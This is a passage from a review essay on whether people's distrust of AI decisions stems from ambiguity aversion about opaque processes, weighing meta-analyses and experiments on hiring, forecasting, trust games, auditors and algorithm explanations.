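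The decline since 2020 is harder to interpret. Zehnle's newest studies date from 2023, before most people had much experience with the current generation of chatbots. In the studies published from 2020 onward, people no longer judged AI less competent than humans (0.02), but they still felt less positive about it (−0.17) and were less willing to use it (−0.19). Ambiguity aversion could explain the difference, but so could a dislike of machines. The comparison is rough because different experiments measured different responses.

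The meta-analyses include too few relevant comparisons to show whether explanations help. The average was −0.22 in studies that explained the AI and −0.21 in those that did not, but only 13 comparisons included an explanation. The statistical uncertainty is large enough that explanations might close the whole gap or double it. Li and colleagues also found no clear effect of telling people how a system works, but they had only seven such comparisons.

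### Which settings produce aversion

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (*Psychological Bulletin*, 2025) proposes that people prefer AI only when it seems more capable than humans and the task does not seem to need a personal approach. Across 442 comparisons, people preferred AI when both conditions held (*d* = 0.27) and preferred humans otherwise (*d* = −0.50). Forecasting sales meets both conditions, according to MIT Sloan.

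Neither condition concerns how well people understand the AI. Perceived capability belongs to the explanation from beliefs about accuracy, and the need for a personal approach resembles the fear of being treated as an average case. If these two conditions mostly account for when people distrust AI, there is less for the ambiguity account to explain. However, coders rated the tasks after the fact, so the ratings may not match what the participants thought. The coders may also have rated AI as less capable in tasks where its methods seemed mysterious.

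Whether people have to act on the advice also matters. A meta-analysis by Jin, Yang, Freling and Janakiraman, summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, found that people preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but bystanders who only evaluated the advice rated human and AI advice about equally. The preference for humans was also weaker when the decision had little personal relevance. Antoniou's participants were closer to bystanders, since they judged answers to questions that did not affect them beyond the small payment.

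Gelbrich and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Customers rated automated agents as less warm and less competent than human ones, but the difference in what customers did, such as choosing or buying, was close to zero. The two results may be compatible, because rating a piece of text is different from rating the agent that produced it, and buying a product is different from following health advice. But taken together, they show that neither attitudes nor actions reliably reveal more distrust.

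The reviews also disagree about robots. *AI aversion or appreciation?* reports that people's preference for AI is stronger when the AI has a physical body, while Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded most negatively to robots. Either finding could depend on which few studies the review happened to include.

People's reluctance to rely on an AI can vary with the setting, even when the AI stays the same. In *Algorithm Aversion in Joint Decision-Making*, Ulqinaku, Cakanlar and Sarial Abi found in five studies that people were less averse to an algorithm's recommendations when choosing with someone else than when choosing alone, because they cared more about neutrality in joint choices. Choosing together, as when a couple picks a film, doesn't give people any more knowledge of the algorithm.

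### Applying for a job when an AI is judging

Within hiring alone, experiments show both aversion to AI and appreciation of it. In *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026), participants wrote a job application and then decided whether to submit it under each of four procedures: evaluation by a human, by ChatGPT, by a human with advice from ChatGPT, or by ChatGPT with advice from a human. Those who applied competed for a high payment, while those who didn't received a safe payment.

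The share of women who applied was 4.6 percentage points lower when ChatGPT evaluated applications alone than when a human did, and the share of men was 3.2 points lower. Having a human work with ChatGPT did not fully remove this reluctance to apply.

This resembles Ellsberg's choice, because participants weighed a safe payment against a prize with unclear odds. Most of the drop came from people who had avoided competition in an earlier task, and such people may also dislike unclear odds. But Irlenbusch and colleagues measured competitiveness, not attitudes to ambiguity. Women who avoided competition received the best scores of any group from ChatGPT, but they underestimated their chances and applied least often, so pessimism about their own applications could have kept them from applying even if they didn't mind unclear odds.

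Applicants seem to prefer whichever evaluator they expect to favour them, and in some settings that is AI. Irlenbusch and colleagues describe field research by Avery and others in which the prospect of AI assessment more than doubled the share of women among top applicants for technology jobs, largely because women expected AI to be less prejudiced. Irlenbusch and colleagues also cite a study in which strong performers tended to prefer an algorithm and weaker ones a human recruiter, who they thought might look beyond their results.

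### Worried about AI and using it anyway

Many people tell pollsters that AI worries them, and more than a billion people use it. Neither the polls nor the usage figures show whether people distrust AI decisions, because neither measures whether people would accept a particular decision from an AI system that they would accept from a person.

A poll about AI in general also picks up fears about jobs, fraud, surveillance or loss of human control. Some of these fears depend on AI working very well. A person can want stricter laws on AI and still follow its reading of a scan. Answers also depend on what people have just been thinking about. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* reports that, in a study of discrimination in public-sector hiring, people who had first considered the failings of human decision-makers found AI less problematic.

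Usage figures have the opposite weakness. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft an email can read the draft before sending it, and someone who asks it about a rash at midnight may have no doctor to ask instead. People also use AI because it is fast and cheap. Usage figures don't show how often people follow the AI's advice, or whether they would choose it over an equally accurate person who was just as easy to reach.

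### What the ambiguity account now has to predict

If aversion appears only in some settings, the opacity of AI systems cannot fully explain it. Logg's participants preferred the algorithm even though they knew almost nothing about how it worked. The ambiguity account therefore has to predict which opaque systems people will avoid.

One defence is that people can dislike an unknown process and still choose it. Suppose someone thinks an algorithm is right 80% of the time and a stranger 60%, and treats the algorithm as 5 points worse because its method is unclear. They will still choose the algorithm, by 75 to 60. This fits the airline task, where participants were far more confident in the algorithm's estimate than in the human one. Appreciation doesn't rule out ambiguity aversion, but it does mean beliefs about accuracy can easily outweigh that aversion.

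Another defence is that Logg's participants felt they understood the algorithm. When Logg and colleagues asked 226 people what an algorithm is, most described a calculation or a step-by-step procedure. People may feel they know roughly how a calculation could estimate a weight or predict a chart position, but not how a system could diagnose cancer. This would explain why aversion depends on the task. However, Logg and colleagues did not ask participants how well they understood the particular algorithm.

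The ambiguity account has more difficulty explaining the comparison between experts and non-experts. If people feel they understand others by putting themselves in their place, as Bonezzi and colleagues argue, they should find this easier with an ordinary person guessing a weight than with a radiologist reading a scan. They should therefore prefer ordinary people over AI more strongly than they prefer experts over AI. In Zehnle's figures, however, people clearly prefer experts to AI but show no preference between non-experts and AI. People presumably expect experts to be more accurate than non-experts, which could hide an effect of ambiguity, so a fair test would compare an expert and a non-expert with the same known success rate against the same AI system.

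## Whether ambiguity attitudes differ between human and machine sources

When someone prefers a doctor to an AI system, the choice alone doesn't show whether they think the doctor is more accurate or dislike the AI's unclear odds. Economists can measure a person's attitude to unclear odds without knowing what that person thinks the odds are. If the ambiguity account is right, these measurements should show that people perceive more ambiguity in machines than in humans and dislike it.

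### Separating attitudes from beliefs

The method starts with matching probabilities. Suppose an analyst forecasts a share price, and a participant will win €20 if the forecast is off by less than 5%. The experimenter also offers a lottery with the same prize and a known chance of winning, and varies that chance until the participant doesn't care which they get. If this happens at 57%, the participant's matching probability for the bet on the forecast is 57%.

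A single matching probability mixes belief and attitude. The participant may believe that the chance is 57%, or may believe that it is 65% and dislike the uncertainty. The experimenter therefore asks about three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, and then about each pair of them. The table shows two invented participants who both put the chance of a small miss at 60%, a medium one at 30% and a large one at 10%.

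| The bet pays if the forecast misses by | First participant | Second participant |
|---|---|---|
| less than 5% | 60% | 57% |
| 5% to 10% | 30% | 43.5% |
| more than 10% | 10% | 34.5% |
| *Average for single outcomes* | *33.3%* | *45%* |
| less than 10% | 90% | 70.5% |
| less than 5% or more than 10% | 70% | 61.5% |
| more than 5% | 40% | 48% |
| *Average for pairs* | *66.7%* | *60%* |

The first participant is neutral towards ambiguity, so their matching probabilities equal their beliefs. A neutral person's three single outcomes always average one third, because their probabilities add up to 100%, and the pairs always average two thirds. This holds for any beliefs, so the experimenter can read attitudes from the averages alone. Two indexes summarise them, where m̄s is the average for single outcomes and m̄c the average for pairs:

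b = 1 − m̄s − m̄c

a = 3 × (1/3 − (m̄c − m̄s)).

The index b measures ambiguity aversion and is positive when a person values the bets too low overall and negative when they value them too high. The index a measures a-insensitivity and is 0 for someone who values a pair 0.333 above a single outcome, and 1 for someone who values both the same. For the second participant, b is 1 − 0.45 − 0.60 = −0.05 and a is 3 × (0.333 − 0.15) = 0.55, so this person is slightly ambiguity-seeking and strongly insensitive.

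Henkel (2022), in *Experimental Evidence on the Relationship between Perceived Ambiguity and Likelihood Insensitivity*, used matching probabilities to find out where likelihood insensitivity comes from. Participants bet on future weather, gave their best guess of each event's probability, and said how precise they thought that guess was, which gave Henkel a range of probabilities for each event. When Henkel moved the events further into the future, the ranges widened and participants became more insensitive. Insensitivity increased most in the people whose ranges widened most. Across individuals, the width of the ranges correlated with insensitivity (between 0.40 and 0.54) but not with ambiguity aversion.

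The value of a indicates how much ambiguity people perceive in a source, and b indicates whether they dislike it. The ambiguity account is right only if a is higher for machines and b is positive. In the alpha-maxmin model, b equals (2α − 1) × a, where α is the weight on the worst case. More perceived ambiguity therefore makes a source less attractive to someone with α above 0.5 and more attractive to someone with α below 0.5.

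In *Ambiguity Attitudes About Investments*, Anantanasuwong, Kouwenberg and colleagues measured investors' aversion to ambiguity and how much ambiguity they perceived in a familiar company's shares, a local stock index, a foreign stock index and a cryptocurrency. Investors who were averse to ambiguity about one asset tended to be averse to it about the others, but the amount of ambiguity they perceived depended on the asset. This suggests that if people treat human and machine sources differently, the difference is more likely to be in perceived ambiguity (a) than in ambiguity aversion (b).

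### Human and machine analysts

*Trusting Human Versus Machine Predictions as a Decision Under Ambiguity* reports the most direct test, a laboratory finance experiment with money at stake that compared trust in forecasts by a human analyst and a machine-learning analyst. The experiment measured participants' ambiguity attitudes towards each analyst's accuracy and how accurate they expected each to be. Participants were ambiguity-seeking and ambiguity-insensitive to a similar degree towards both analysts. They expected the machine to be more accurate, and this optimism predicted higher trust in the machine than in the human.

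These results undercut the ambiguity account. Participants seem to have perceived about as much ambiguity in the human as in the machine, since they were similarly insensitive to both. They also did not dislike the ambiguity, and even if they had, disliking it equally in both analysts could not have produced a preference for the human.

A defender could appeal to the competence hypothesis, but a reluctance to bet in ignorance should also raise b. Heath and Tversky's students undervalued both sides of an unfamiliar question, and a positive b indicates that kind of undervaluation. If participants had felt more ignorant about the machine and minded it, they should have undervalued bets on both its success and its failure, and b should have been higher for the machine.

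The more insensitive participants were, the less their trust depended on their beliefs. If the insensitivity of the second participant in the table carries over, they will treat a machine they think is right 80% of the time as if it were right 66% of the time, and a human they think is right 60% of the time as if they were right 57% of the time. The machine's advantage shrinks from 20 points to 9. A distaste for machines worth 10 points would then be enough to make them choose the human, although it would not change the choice of someone who took the full 20 points into account. Insensitivity applies to humans and machines alike, but it can still help algorithm aversion persist despite good evidence that a machine is accurate, and it would also make people less likely to stop using a bad machine.

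The same insensitivity appears when people decide whether to trust each other. Henkel cites a 2019 study by Li, Turmunkh and Wakker in which more insensitive people were less likely to act on their beliefs about how trustworthy others were. In *Ambiguity and expectation-neglect in dilemmas of interpersonal trust*, expectations about other people affected trust more when they rested on precise probabilities than on ambiguous ones. Unclear odds seem to weaken the link between belief and trust whether the source is a person or a machine.

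Participants with more financial knowledge responded less to differences in the analysts' accuracy. The study's explanation is that they perceive more ambiguity in the accuracy of forecasts, perhaps because they know how hard markets are to predict. This agrees with Henkel's results and suggests that expertise alone may not make people respond properly to differences in accuracy.

The experiment measured only attitudes to ambiguity about accuracy, and did not compare an explained machine with an unexplained one. It also covered a single financial task in which people trusted the machine more, so there was no algorithm aversion to explain. Fewer people can picture how an analyst arrives at a forecast than how a doctor inspects a mole, so the human and the machine may have seemed equally obscure. In medicine, where people feel they understand the human much better, the two values of a could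 differ.

Its participants may also have been unusual in seeking ambiguity. Fair Observer's *how ambiguity aversion affects investment choices* describes a large sample of investors in which about 58% were ambiguity averse and 30% ambiguity seeking. But those investors were considering assets, not the accuracy of a forecaster.

Other financial experiments have found less trust in AI. In *Man vs. Machine*, Stradi and Verdickt (2024) ran four experiments with 3,600 US participants, who could earn money for their answers. Participants adjusted their expectations of returns in response to an analyst's forecast, but did so less when the analyst had used AI. Stradi and Verdickt attribute this to participants finding AI forecasts less credible. The analyst study reached the opposite result on whether people trust AI, but in both studies trust followed beliefs about how good the forecasts were.

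Another result from this research fits the ambiguity account better. *Do people trust AI on financial decisions?* (University of Auckland, 2024) reports that participants trusted the AI more when they read that it used "ordinary least squares", a basic method of fitting a straight line to data, than when they read that it used "deep learning". The article suggests that people may trust what they understand. However, participants may have expected one method to forecast better than the other. Someone who has never heard of ordinary least squares also learns almost nothing about the process from its name. Measuring a and b separately for each label would show whether the simpler method seemed less ambiguous or merely more accurate.

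### Machines that behave like people

Another group of experiments keeps the odds the same and changes only whether a person or a computer produces the outcome. One uses the trust game, in which one player can send money to another. The experimenter multiplies the money sent, and the second player decides whether to share the proceeds or keep them. Sending money is a bet on unknown odds, but losing also means that another person chose to let you down.

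In *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?*, Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo (2025) replaced the second player with a machine for some participants. The machine shared or kept the money with the same probabilities as human players, so the chance of losing was the same, but participants could not feel betrayed by another person. The replacement did not change participants' ambiguity attitudes or their beliefs about what the second player would do.

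Delle Foglie and colleagues found that participants had the same ambiguity attitudes towards human and machine players. These attitudes influenced how much participants trusted, but could not explain why they trusted the human less than the machine. That difference remained after accounting for ambiguity attitudes and beliefs. Participants also showed more anger towards human players while deciding, as measured by software that reads facial expressions.

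If distrust of AI comes from aversion to ambiguity, people who avoid ambiguous bets should also avoid AI. But they might avoid AI because they are slow to trust anyone. To support the ambiguity account, an experiment would have to show that ambiguity aversion reduces trust in AI more than it reduces trust in an equally accurate person.

In *On whom would I want to depend; humans or computers?*, Farjam (2019) removed the possibility of betrayal. Participants chose whether their outcome would depend on decisions other people had made or on states a computer had generated. Those people had decided in a morally neutral setting, without knowing that anyone else would be affected. Participants still preferred to depend on the computer, even when both options had the same distribution of outcomes.

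Neither betrayal nor a worse chance of winning can explain Farjam's result, which also makes the trust game harder to interpret. If people prefer computer-generated uncertainty even when nobody can betray them, that preference may explain part of the extra trust in Delle Foglie's machine, and betrayal aversion the rest. Farjam makes the general point that replacing a human with a computer in an experiment may change people's preferences as well as remove what the researcher meant to remove.

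Ambiguity may still be involved, but with the human as the ambiguous source. Fox and colleagues found that pure chance bothers people less than not knowing a fact that somebody could know. A state generated by a computer looks like pure chance, while another person's decision is a fact that somebody already knows. On this reading, people avoided human-driven uncertainty for the same reason they avoid Ellsberg's unknown urn.

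These two experiments are evidence against a general reluctance to depend on machines, but they don't test a reluctance to depend on hidden methods. Farjam's computer supplied outcomes, and Delle Foglie's copied the frequencies of human choices. An AI system that diagnoses cancer, by contrast, has a method that its users don't know, though its makers may.

### Human and machine auditors with hidden rules

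In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025) varied whether people knew the auditor's method, for both a human and a machine auditor. In December 2023, 170 students at Paderborn University each drew a numbered card in private and reported the number. One randomly chosen student per session would receive €15 times the number they reported, after an auditor processed the report. Unknown to the students, almost every card was a 2, so Protte and Mir Djawadi could treat any report above 2 as a lie.

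The auditor followed the same rules in every group. Higher reports were more likely to trigger a check of the card, and a check was more likely to lead to a penalty when the lie was bigger. If chosen, a student with a 2 would receive €30 for reporting it honestly, an average of €51 for reporting a 4, and an average of €60 for reporting a 6. Half of the groups read the rules, while the others read only that a human or a machine would decide whether to check the card and whether to reduce the payment.

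| Auditor and rules | Students | Honest | Lied, but not fully | Reported a 6 | Average exaggeration among those who lied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, known rules | 48 | 52% | 35% | 13% | 2.26 |
| Machine, known rules | 41 | 51% | 39% | 10% | 2.40 |
| Human, hidden rules | 43 | 60% | 19% | 21% | 3.06 |
| Machine, hidden rules | 38 | 42% | 11% | 47% | 3.73 |

When students knew the rules, they behaved almost identically towards the human and the machine. When the rules were hidden, students who lied to the machine exaggerated by 0.67 more than those who lied to the human, compared with 0.14 more when the rules were known. Revealing the rules therefore removed 79% of the difference in exaggeration ((0.67 − 0.14) ÷ 0.67). This would strongly support the ambiguity account if exaggeration measured distrust.

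However, students took bigger risks when they didn't know the auditor's rules, especially when the auditor was a machine. A student who reports a 6 after drawing a 2 is betting that the auditor will miss or forgive the lie. Hiding the rules raised the share who took the biggest bet from 10% to 47% with the machine auditor, and from 13% to 21% with the human one. People who dislike unknown odds should take this bet less often when the rules are hidden, and least often when the auditor is also a machine.

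Beliefs about how the auditors work could explain this. Students who knew the rules could see that a small lie was safer than a big one. Those who didn't had less reason to stop at a small lie, though they might still have expected a human to overlook one, since participants in all four groups said that humans have more discretion than machines. If they imagined that a machine would treat every mismatch alike, anyone willing to lie to it had good reason to report a 6. Shame is a less convincing explanation. Earlier experiments found that people lie more to machines, possibly because they care less about being judged by a machine, but here the students lied equally to both when they knew the rules.

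The groups were small, and the test comparing human and machine under hidden rules included only students who had lied, 17 in one group and 22 in the other (p = 0.044). Counting all students gives a firmer result. Hiding the rules increased the share of full lies by about 29 percentage points more for the machine than for the human, or roughly 2.4 standard errors. The overall share of students who lied did not differ significantly between the four groups.

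The analyst experiment found the same attitudes towards humans and machines, but people in Protte and Mir Djawadi's experiment responded to hidden rules differently depending on whether a human or a machine applied them. The two results may be compatible, because Protte and Mir Djawadi did not measure ambiguity attitudes, and their students may only have expected human and machine auditors to act differently. The students also wanted the auditor to fail, whereas an overseer deciding whether to follow an AI system wants it to succeed and may imagine its hidden workings less favourably.

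### Whether ambiguity-averse people respond differently to explanations

If distrust of AI comes from ambiguity aversion, explanations should matter most to people who dislike ambiguity. Schmidt and Biessmann, in *Calibrating Human-AI Collaboration*, looked for such a difference among 248 online workers. The workers first chose between a sure $0.25 and a series of lotteries, some with known odds and some with partly hidden ones. From these choices Schmidt and Biessmann estimated a number β for each worker. In their model, a person treats a lottery with an even chance of winning as if the chance were

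0.5 − β × A ÷ 2,

where A is the share of the odds that is hidden. A worker with β = 0.4 who can't see half of the odds therefore bets as if the chance were 40%. A worker with a negative β treats the hidden odds as better than even.

The workers then judged whether 50 film reviews were positive or negative. One group saw only the reviews. Another also saw a machine-learning model's predictions, with the three words that most influenced each prediction highlighted, and the last group saw the model's confidence as well. The model was right on 80% of the reviews, slightly better than people usually do alone. Workers who saw its predictions agreed with it more often, but mainly on reviews it got wrong, so they were no more accurate overall.

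Ambiguity attitudes made no significant difference to this effect, but risk attitudes did. Workers who disliked risk moved further towards the model's answers than those who tolerated it. The increase was largest when the model's confidence was not shown, although a person who dislikes unclear odds should prefer a prediction with a stated probability to one without.

This is weak evidence against the ambiguity account. The sample had 124 ambiguity-averse and 124 ambiguity-tolerant workers, but 103 of the averse workers also disliked risk, which makes the two attitudes hard to separate. Only 21 workers disliked ambiguity but tolerated risk, or about seven for each version of the task. Schmidt and Biessmann say that some groups were too small to reveal an effect. The experiment also had no group that saw the model's predictions without highlighted words, so it can't show whether explanations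 made ambiguity-averse people agree more with the model. Seeing any prediction could have caused the increase in agreement.

Schmidt and Biessmann expected ambiguity tolerance to have an effect because of research on trust between people. In *Tolerance to ambiguous uncertainty predicts prosocial behavior*, participants who were more tolerant of ambiguity entrusted more money to an untrustworthy partner, while their tolerance of risk made no difference. Ambiguity tolerance did not predict how much they entrusted to a trustworthy partner. Schmidt and Biessmann suggest that ambiguity tolerance matters less when people deal with AI. The ambiguity account implies that it should matter more, but labelling film reviews with a model's help is too unlike entrusting money to a stranger to support the comparison.

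### A trial of precise and vague accuracy figures

People prefer forecasters who give precise probabilities. In *Ambiguity and Conflict Aversion When Uncertainty Is in the Outcomes*, participants chose between companies that forecast the chance of rain. The estimated odds of preferring a precise forecast to an ambiguous one were about 3.6 to 1, and fell to about 2.9 to 1 after participants had seen the weather. But participants also tended to judge the precise forecast more accurate, by odds of about 2.6 to 1, so some may have chosen it because it seemed more accurate rather than because they disliked ambiguity.

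Nguyen's trial is designed to separate these two motives when advice comes from an AI system. In it, 300 participants will estimate the calories in three photographed meals, see an AI system's estimate of each, and then give a final answer. They will be paid for accuracy. Before they start, 125 of them will read that the system was "accurate in 80 of 100 cases", where accurate means within 15% of the true value. Another 125 will read that it was accurate in 65 to 95 of 100 cases and that no more precise figure is available. The remaining 50 will read nothing about accuracy. The AI's estimates will be the same for everyone, so any difference between the groups in how much weight they give the advice must come from what they read.

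Both statements have the same midpoint, so someone who cares only about expected accuracy should rely on the system equally after reading either. Nguyen predicts that the range will lower reliance among ambiguity-averse participants, raise it among ambiguity-seeking ones and have no effect on neutral ones. If a group contains similar numbers of averse and seeking people, these effects could cancel out, and experiments that compare only average reliance could miss them even though most of the group responded to the ambiguity.

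The trial therefore measures each person's ambiguity attitude with real urns like Ellsberg's, and again later with a different kind of question. Participants also estimate how many of 100 comparable estimates the system would get right, giving a best guess and a lowest and highest figure. These answers will show whether participants who read the range became less certain about the system or just more pessimistic. A separate question checks that the range seemed uncertain and not just confusing.

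Nguyen states in advance that the trial can support the prediction but can't refute it. The trial can reliably detect the effect if the range raises the weight on advice by about 0.15 for the most ambiguity-seeking participants and lowers it by the same amount for the most averse. Nguyen calculates an 85% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size, or 62% if imprecise measurement of participants' attitudes makes the effect look about a quarter smaller. A statistically non-significant result could therefore mean either that there is no effect or that the sample was too small. The trial is due to end on 31 December 2026, and its registration contains no results.

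A clear positive result would show that unclear accuracy lowers some people's reliance on AI. It would not answer the main question, because every participant receives advice from an AI system and neither statement describes how the system works. To test whether unclear accuracy explains a preference for humans, the trial would need two more groups who receive the same calorie estimates from a dietitian, one with the exact figure and one with the range. If the range reduced reliance on the dietitian just as much, dislike of unclear accuracy would not explain why people prefer the dietitian.

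## Whether revealing the process makes people accept AI decisions

European Union data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer profiles them. If people avoid AI mainly because they don't know how it decides, such information should make them more willing to accept its decisions. Several research teams have tested this by explaining an algorithm to some participants but not to others and comparing the two groups' choices.

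### A hiring algorithm with nothing hidden

Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2022) fully disclosed an algorithm in *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms*. In their online experiment, 744 Americans acted as workers and 754 as managers. Workers solved visual puzzles, counted zeros in a grid, and then did a "job" that mixed the two tasks. They then chose whether a manager or an algorithm would decide between hiring them and hiring another worker. Being hired was worth 50 pence.

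The managers first studied the scores and gender of 20 workers, so they could learn what predicts success in the job. They then picked the better worker in each of 20 pairs. Finally, they could keep their own picks or let the algorithm decide, and they earned £2 if the pick in one randomly drawn pair was right. The algorithm was right in 67% of pairs and the managers in 56%, so on average managers would earn more by letting the algorithm decide.

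Participants knew that the algorithm used the two task scores and that it had learned from the results of at least 200 workers. In every group but one, it also used gender, and participants knew this too. Nobody learned how often it was right. One group of workers and one group of managers also saw the entire method:

predicted job score = 0.33 × first task + 0.39 × second task − 0.35 (if male) + 2.6.

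The algorithm hired whoever had the higher predicted score. For example, a woman who solved 4 puzzles and 6 counting exercises would get 0.33 × 4 + 0.39 × 6 + 2.6 = 6.26. A man who solved 5 puzzles and 6 counting exercises would get 6.24, so the algorithm would hire the woman even though he had done slightly better on the tasks. The algorithm deducted points from men because women had done better in the job than men with the same task scores. Anyone with a calculator could reproduce every decision, so people who understood the equation faced no process ambiguity.

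| What participants knew or received | Workers choosing the algorithm | Managers handing over to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Basic description | 46.7% | 34.1% |
| The whole equation | 50.6% | 32.2% |
| Basic description of an algorithm that ignores gender | 59.1% | not tested |
| Basic description, plus feedback on their own 20 picks | not tested | 49.8% |

Disclosing the equation made no significant difference to workers (p = 0.38) or managers (p = 0.66). The version of *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms* later published in *Management Science* reports the same conclusion.

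The managers' choices give a usable estimate of the share explained. With the basic description, 65.9% relied on themselves and 34.1% on the algorithm, a gap of 31.8 points. With the equation, the gap was 35.6 points. The share explained is therefore

(31.8 − 35.6) ÷ 31.8 = −12%.

A negative share means the gap grew, though the change is small enough to be chance. If process ambiguity explained more than half of the gap, disclosure would have raised the proportion handing over by at least about 8 points. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 6, so these data fit poorly with the claim that distrust of AI decisions is mostly aversion to an unknown decision process.

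For the workers, the same formula gives 119%, because a gap of 6.7 points in favour of managers became a gap of 1.3 points in favour of the algorithm. This figure means very little because the original gap had a standard error of about 6 points. There may have been no aversion to explain, and the effect of disclosure could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 13. Workers also wanted to be hired, which gave them a reason to prefer the less accurate source if they expected it to favour them. They weren't good at judging which source would do so, since only 50.5% chose the one more likely to hire them, about the same as chance.

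The managers' result also has a weakness, because Dargnies and colleagues did not ask participants how accurate they thought the algorithm was. The researchers suggest that some participants may have found the formula too simple to be any good. If so, seeing it could have reduced ambiguity but also lowered expected accuracy, and the two effects could have cancelled out. The researchers also suggest that some participants may not have understood the formula, even though it came with an explanation in words.

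### What changed people's choices

Unlike the equation, feedback made managers more willing to rely on the algorithm. Some managers learned how many of their 20 picks were right and whether they had overestimated or underestimated that number. Half of them then handed over to the algorithm, compared with a third of those who received no feedback, and the gap between self-reliance and reliance on the algorithm almost vanished.

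With feedback, managers handed the decision to the algorithm more often. This supports the explanation from beliefs about accuracy and fits poorly with the ambiguity account. The feedback showed managers exactly how well they had done but nothing new about the algorithm. In the alpha-maxmin model, a cautious person should then keep the decision, because their own judgement has become the less ambiguous option.

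Overconfidence explains only part of the increase. On average, managers guessed that they had made 11.5 correct picks, when they had actually made 11.2. Dargnies and colleagues found that feedback had a larger effect on managers who had overestimated themselves, by about 3.4 percentage points for each pick. But their regression implies that feedback also made managers whose guess was exactly right about 13 points more likely to hand over the decision, though they learned nothing new about their average performance. Perhaps a score barely above the 10 expected by chance is more discouraging once it is confirmed.

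The change that affected workers' choices was to the algorithm itself. When it ignored gender, 59.1% chose it, compared with 46.7% when it used gender. These workers never saw the equation, so they knew hardly more about its calculations than those in the basic group. They were responding to how the algorithm made decisions rather than to a much clearer view of the process.

### Explanations that lowered acceptance

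*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment at Tapestry, the fashion company that owns Coach and Kate Spade. Staff there decide how many of each product to send to each store, and the experiment gave them recommendations from two models, which Brown describes in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*. For half of the decisions, the model was a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales, which staff could easily follow. For the other half, it was a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales, promotions and holidays, and staff found it much harder to interpret.

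Where staff perceived a lot of uncertainty, they accepted the opaque model's recommendations more often than the simple model's and performed better with them, although the two models were about equally good. Under the ambiguity account, people should accept the simple model's recommendations more often, especially where they feel least sure of the odds.

DeStefano and colleagues then conducted 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made these decisions. When the simple model produced a surprising number, staff tried to work out where it came from. They often made up a story that linked the model's inputs to its output, then used that story to overrule the model. DeStefano and colleagues call this "overconfident troubleshooting", because staff thought they understood the causes better than they did. According to Brown, overruling the simple model lowered sales and made stores run out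 of stock more often.

Staff had nothing to troubleshoot in the opaque model, but they also knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test it. The researchers think both facts mattered, but the experiment can't separate their effects. It also compared two different models rather than one model with and without an explanation. Someone who knows a holiday is coming has a good reason to doubt a formula based only on the last three weeks, so the distrust may have been justified in some cases even though it lowered sales overall.

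Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues avoided these problems in *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* by giving everyone who received advice the same AI. They analysed the choices of 609 online participants who each ran an imaginary bread shop and ordered loaves before knowing the demand. Participants' bonuses depended partly on the shop's profit. A control group ordered without advice. In each of 30 rounds, participants in the other groups entered their own order, saw the AI's recommendation and chose between the two. They would have earned about 10% more on average if they had always followed the AI.

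| What participants learned about the AI | Rounds in which they followed it | Trust in AI afterwards (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| A general description | 45.2% | 4.09 |
| The reasons behind its recommendations | 46.5% | 4.19 |
| How it calculates them, step by step | 39.9% | 3.93 |
| Both the reasons and the calculation | 35.7% | 4.33 |
| Its running profit next to their own | 48.2% | 4.84 |

Participants given the fullest explanation followed the AI about ten percentage points less often than those given only a general description (p = 0.015). Showing only the calculation had a smaller effect, which could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.074). Giving the reasons behind the recommendations made almost no difference, so the drop seems to have come from showing the calculation.

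Participants' comments suggest that the drop came from what Altintas and colleagues call computational overconfidence. Once participants could reproduce the calculation, many apparently thought they could improve on it, but only 52 of the 609 earned more than the AI. Comments are weak evidence about causes, but confusion is an unlikely reason for the drop because Altintas and colleagues included questions to make sure participants understood the explanations.

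### Being allowed to adjust the answer

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, compared knowing how a model works with having some control over its answers. They based their preregistered study on a 2018 experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in which people used an algorithm more when they could slightly modify its forecasts. In the new study, 280 participants used the time, the type of day and the weather to predict how many bikes customers would rent in a given hour. They could earn a bonus of up to £5 for accuracy.

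All participants read that a machine-learning model's predictions of bike demand were off by 80 bikes on average, in a task where average demand was 190. About half also saw a graph for each factor, such as temperature, showing how much each value of that factor raised or lowered the prediction. The model only added these effects together, so the graphs showed its complete logic.

Most participants then chose whether to use the model for all 20 of their predictions or for none. If they used it, some had to accept its predictions unchanged, and others could adjust each one by up to 50 bikes. A third group could change the predictions freely and was not given this choice, so the comparison covers the other 180 people.

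Of the participants who had seen the graphs, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who had not (p = 0.72). Permission to adjust the predictions had a much larger effect, raising the proportion who chose the model from 51.1% to 73.9%. The two effects also seemed to be independent for the accuracy of participants' predictions, as the graphs neither made the freedom to adjust more useful nor replaced it.

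This test comes closer than the hiring experiment to holding accuracy fixed, because everyone knew the model's average error. But it had so few participants that the graphs could have lowered the proportion choosing the model by about 11 points or raised it by 18. Participants also saw the graphs before they knew they would have to choose, and Bohlen and colleagues did not check how closely they had studied them. The result shows that control matters more than passively viewing the model's logic, but understanding that logic could still have a moderate benefit.

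The ambiguity account could explain part of the control effect. Someone who worries that an unknown process will occasionally produce an absurd answer can adjust that answer by 50 bikes, which makes the worst case look less bad. But people who like having a say, or who think they can improve on any model, would behave the same way. Whatever the reason, many people accepted the model without learning anything more about it.

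### Experiments in which disclosure helped

In *Making sense of recommendations*, Yeomans, Shah and colleagues (2019) found evidence more favourable to the ambiguity account when they studied predictions of which jokes people will find funny. Their recommender system predicted this better than strangers, friends or family did. According to *It's No Joke*, a web page that quotes a Forbes article, the team recruited 75 pairs of people, including spouses and close friends, and the algorithm picked the funnier joke 61% of the time, compared with 57% for humans.

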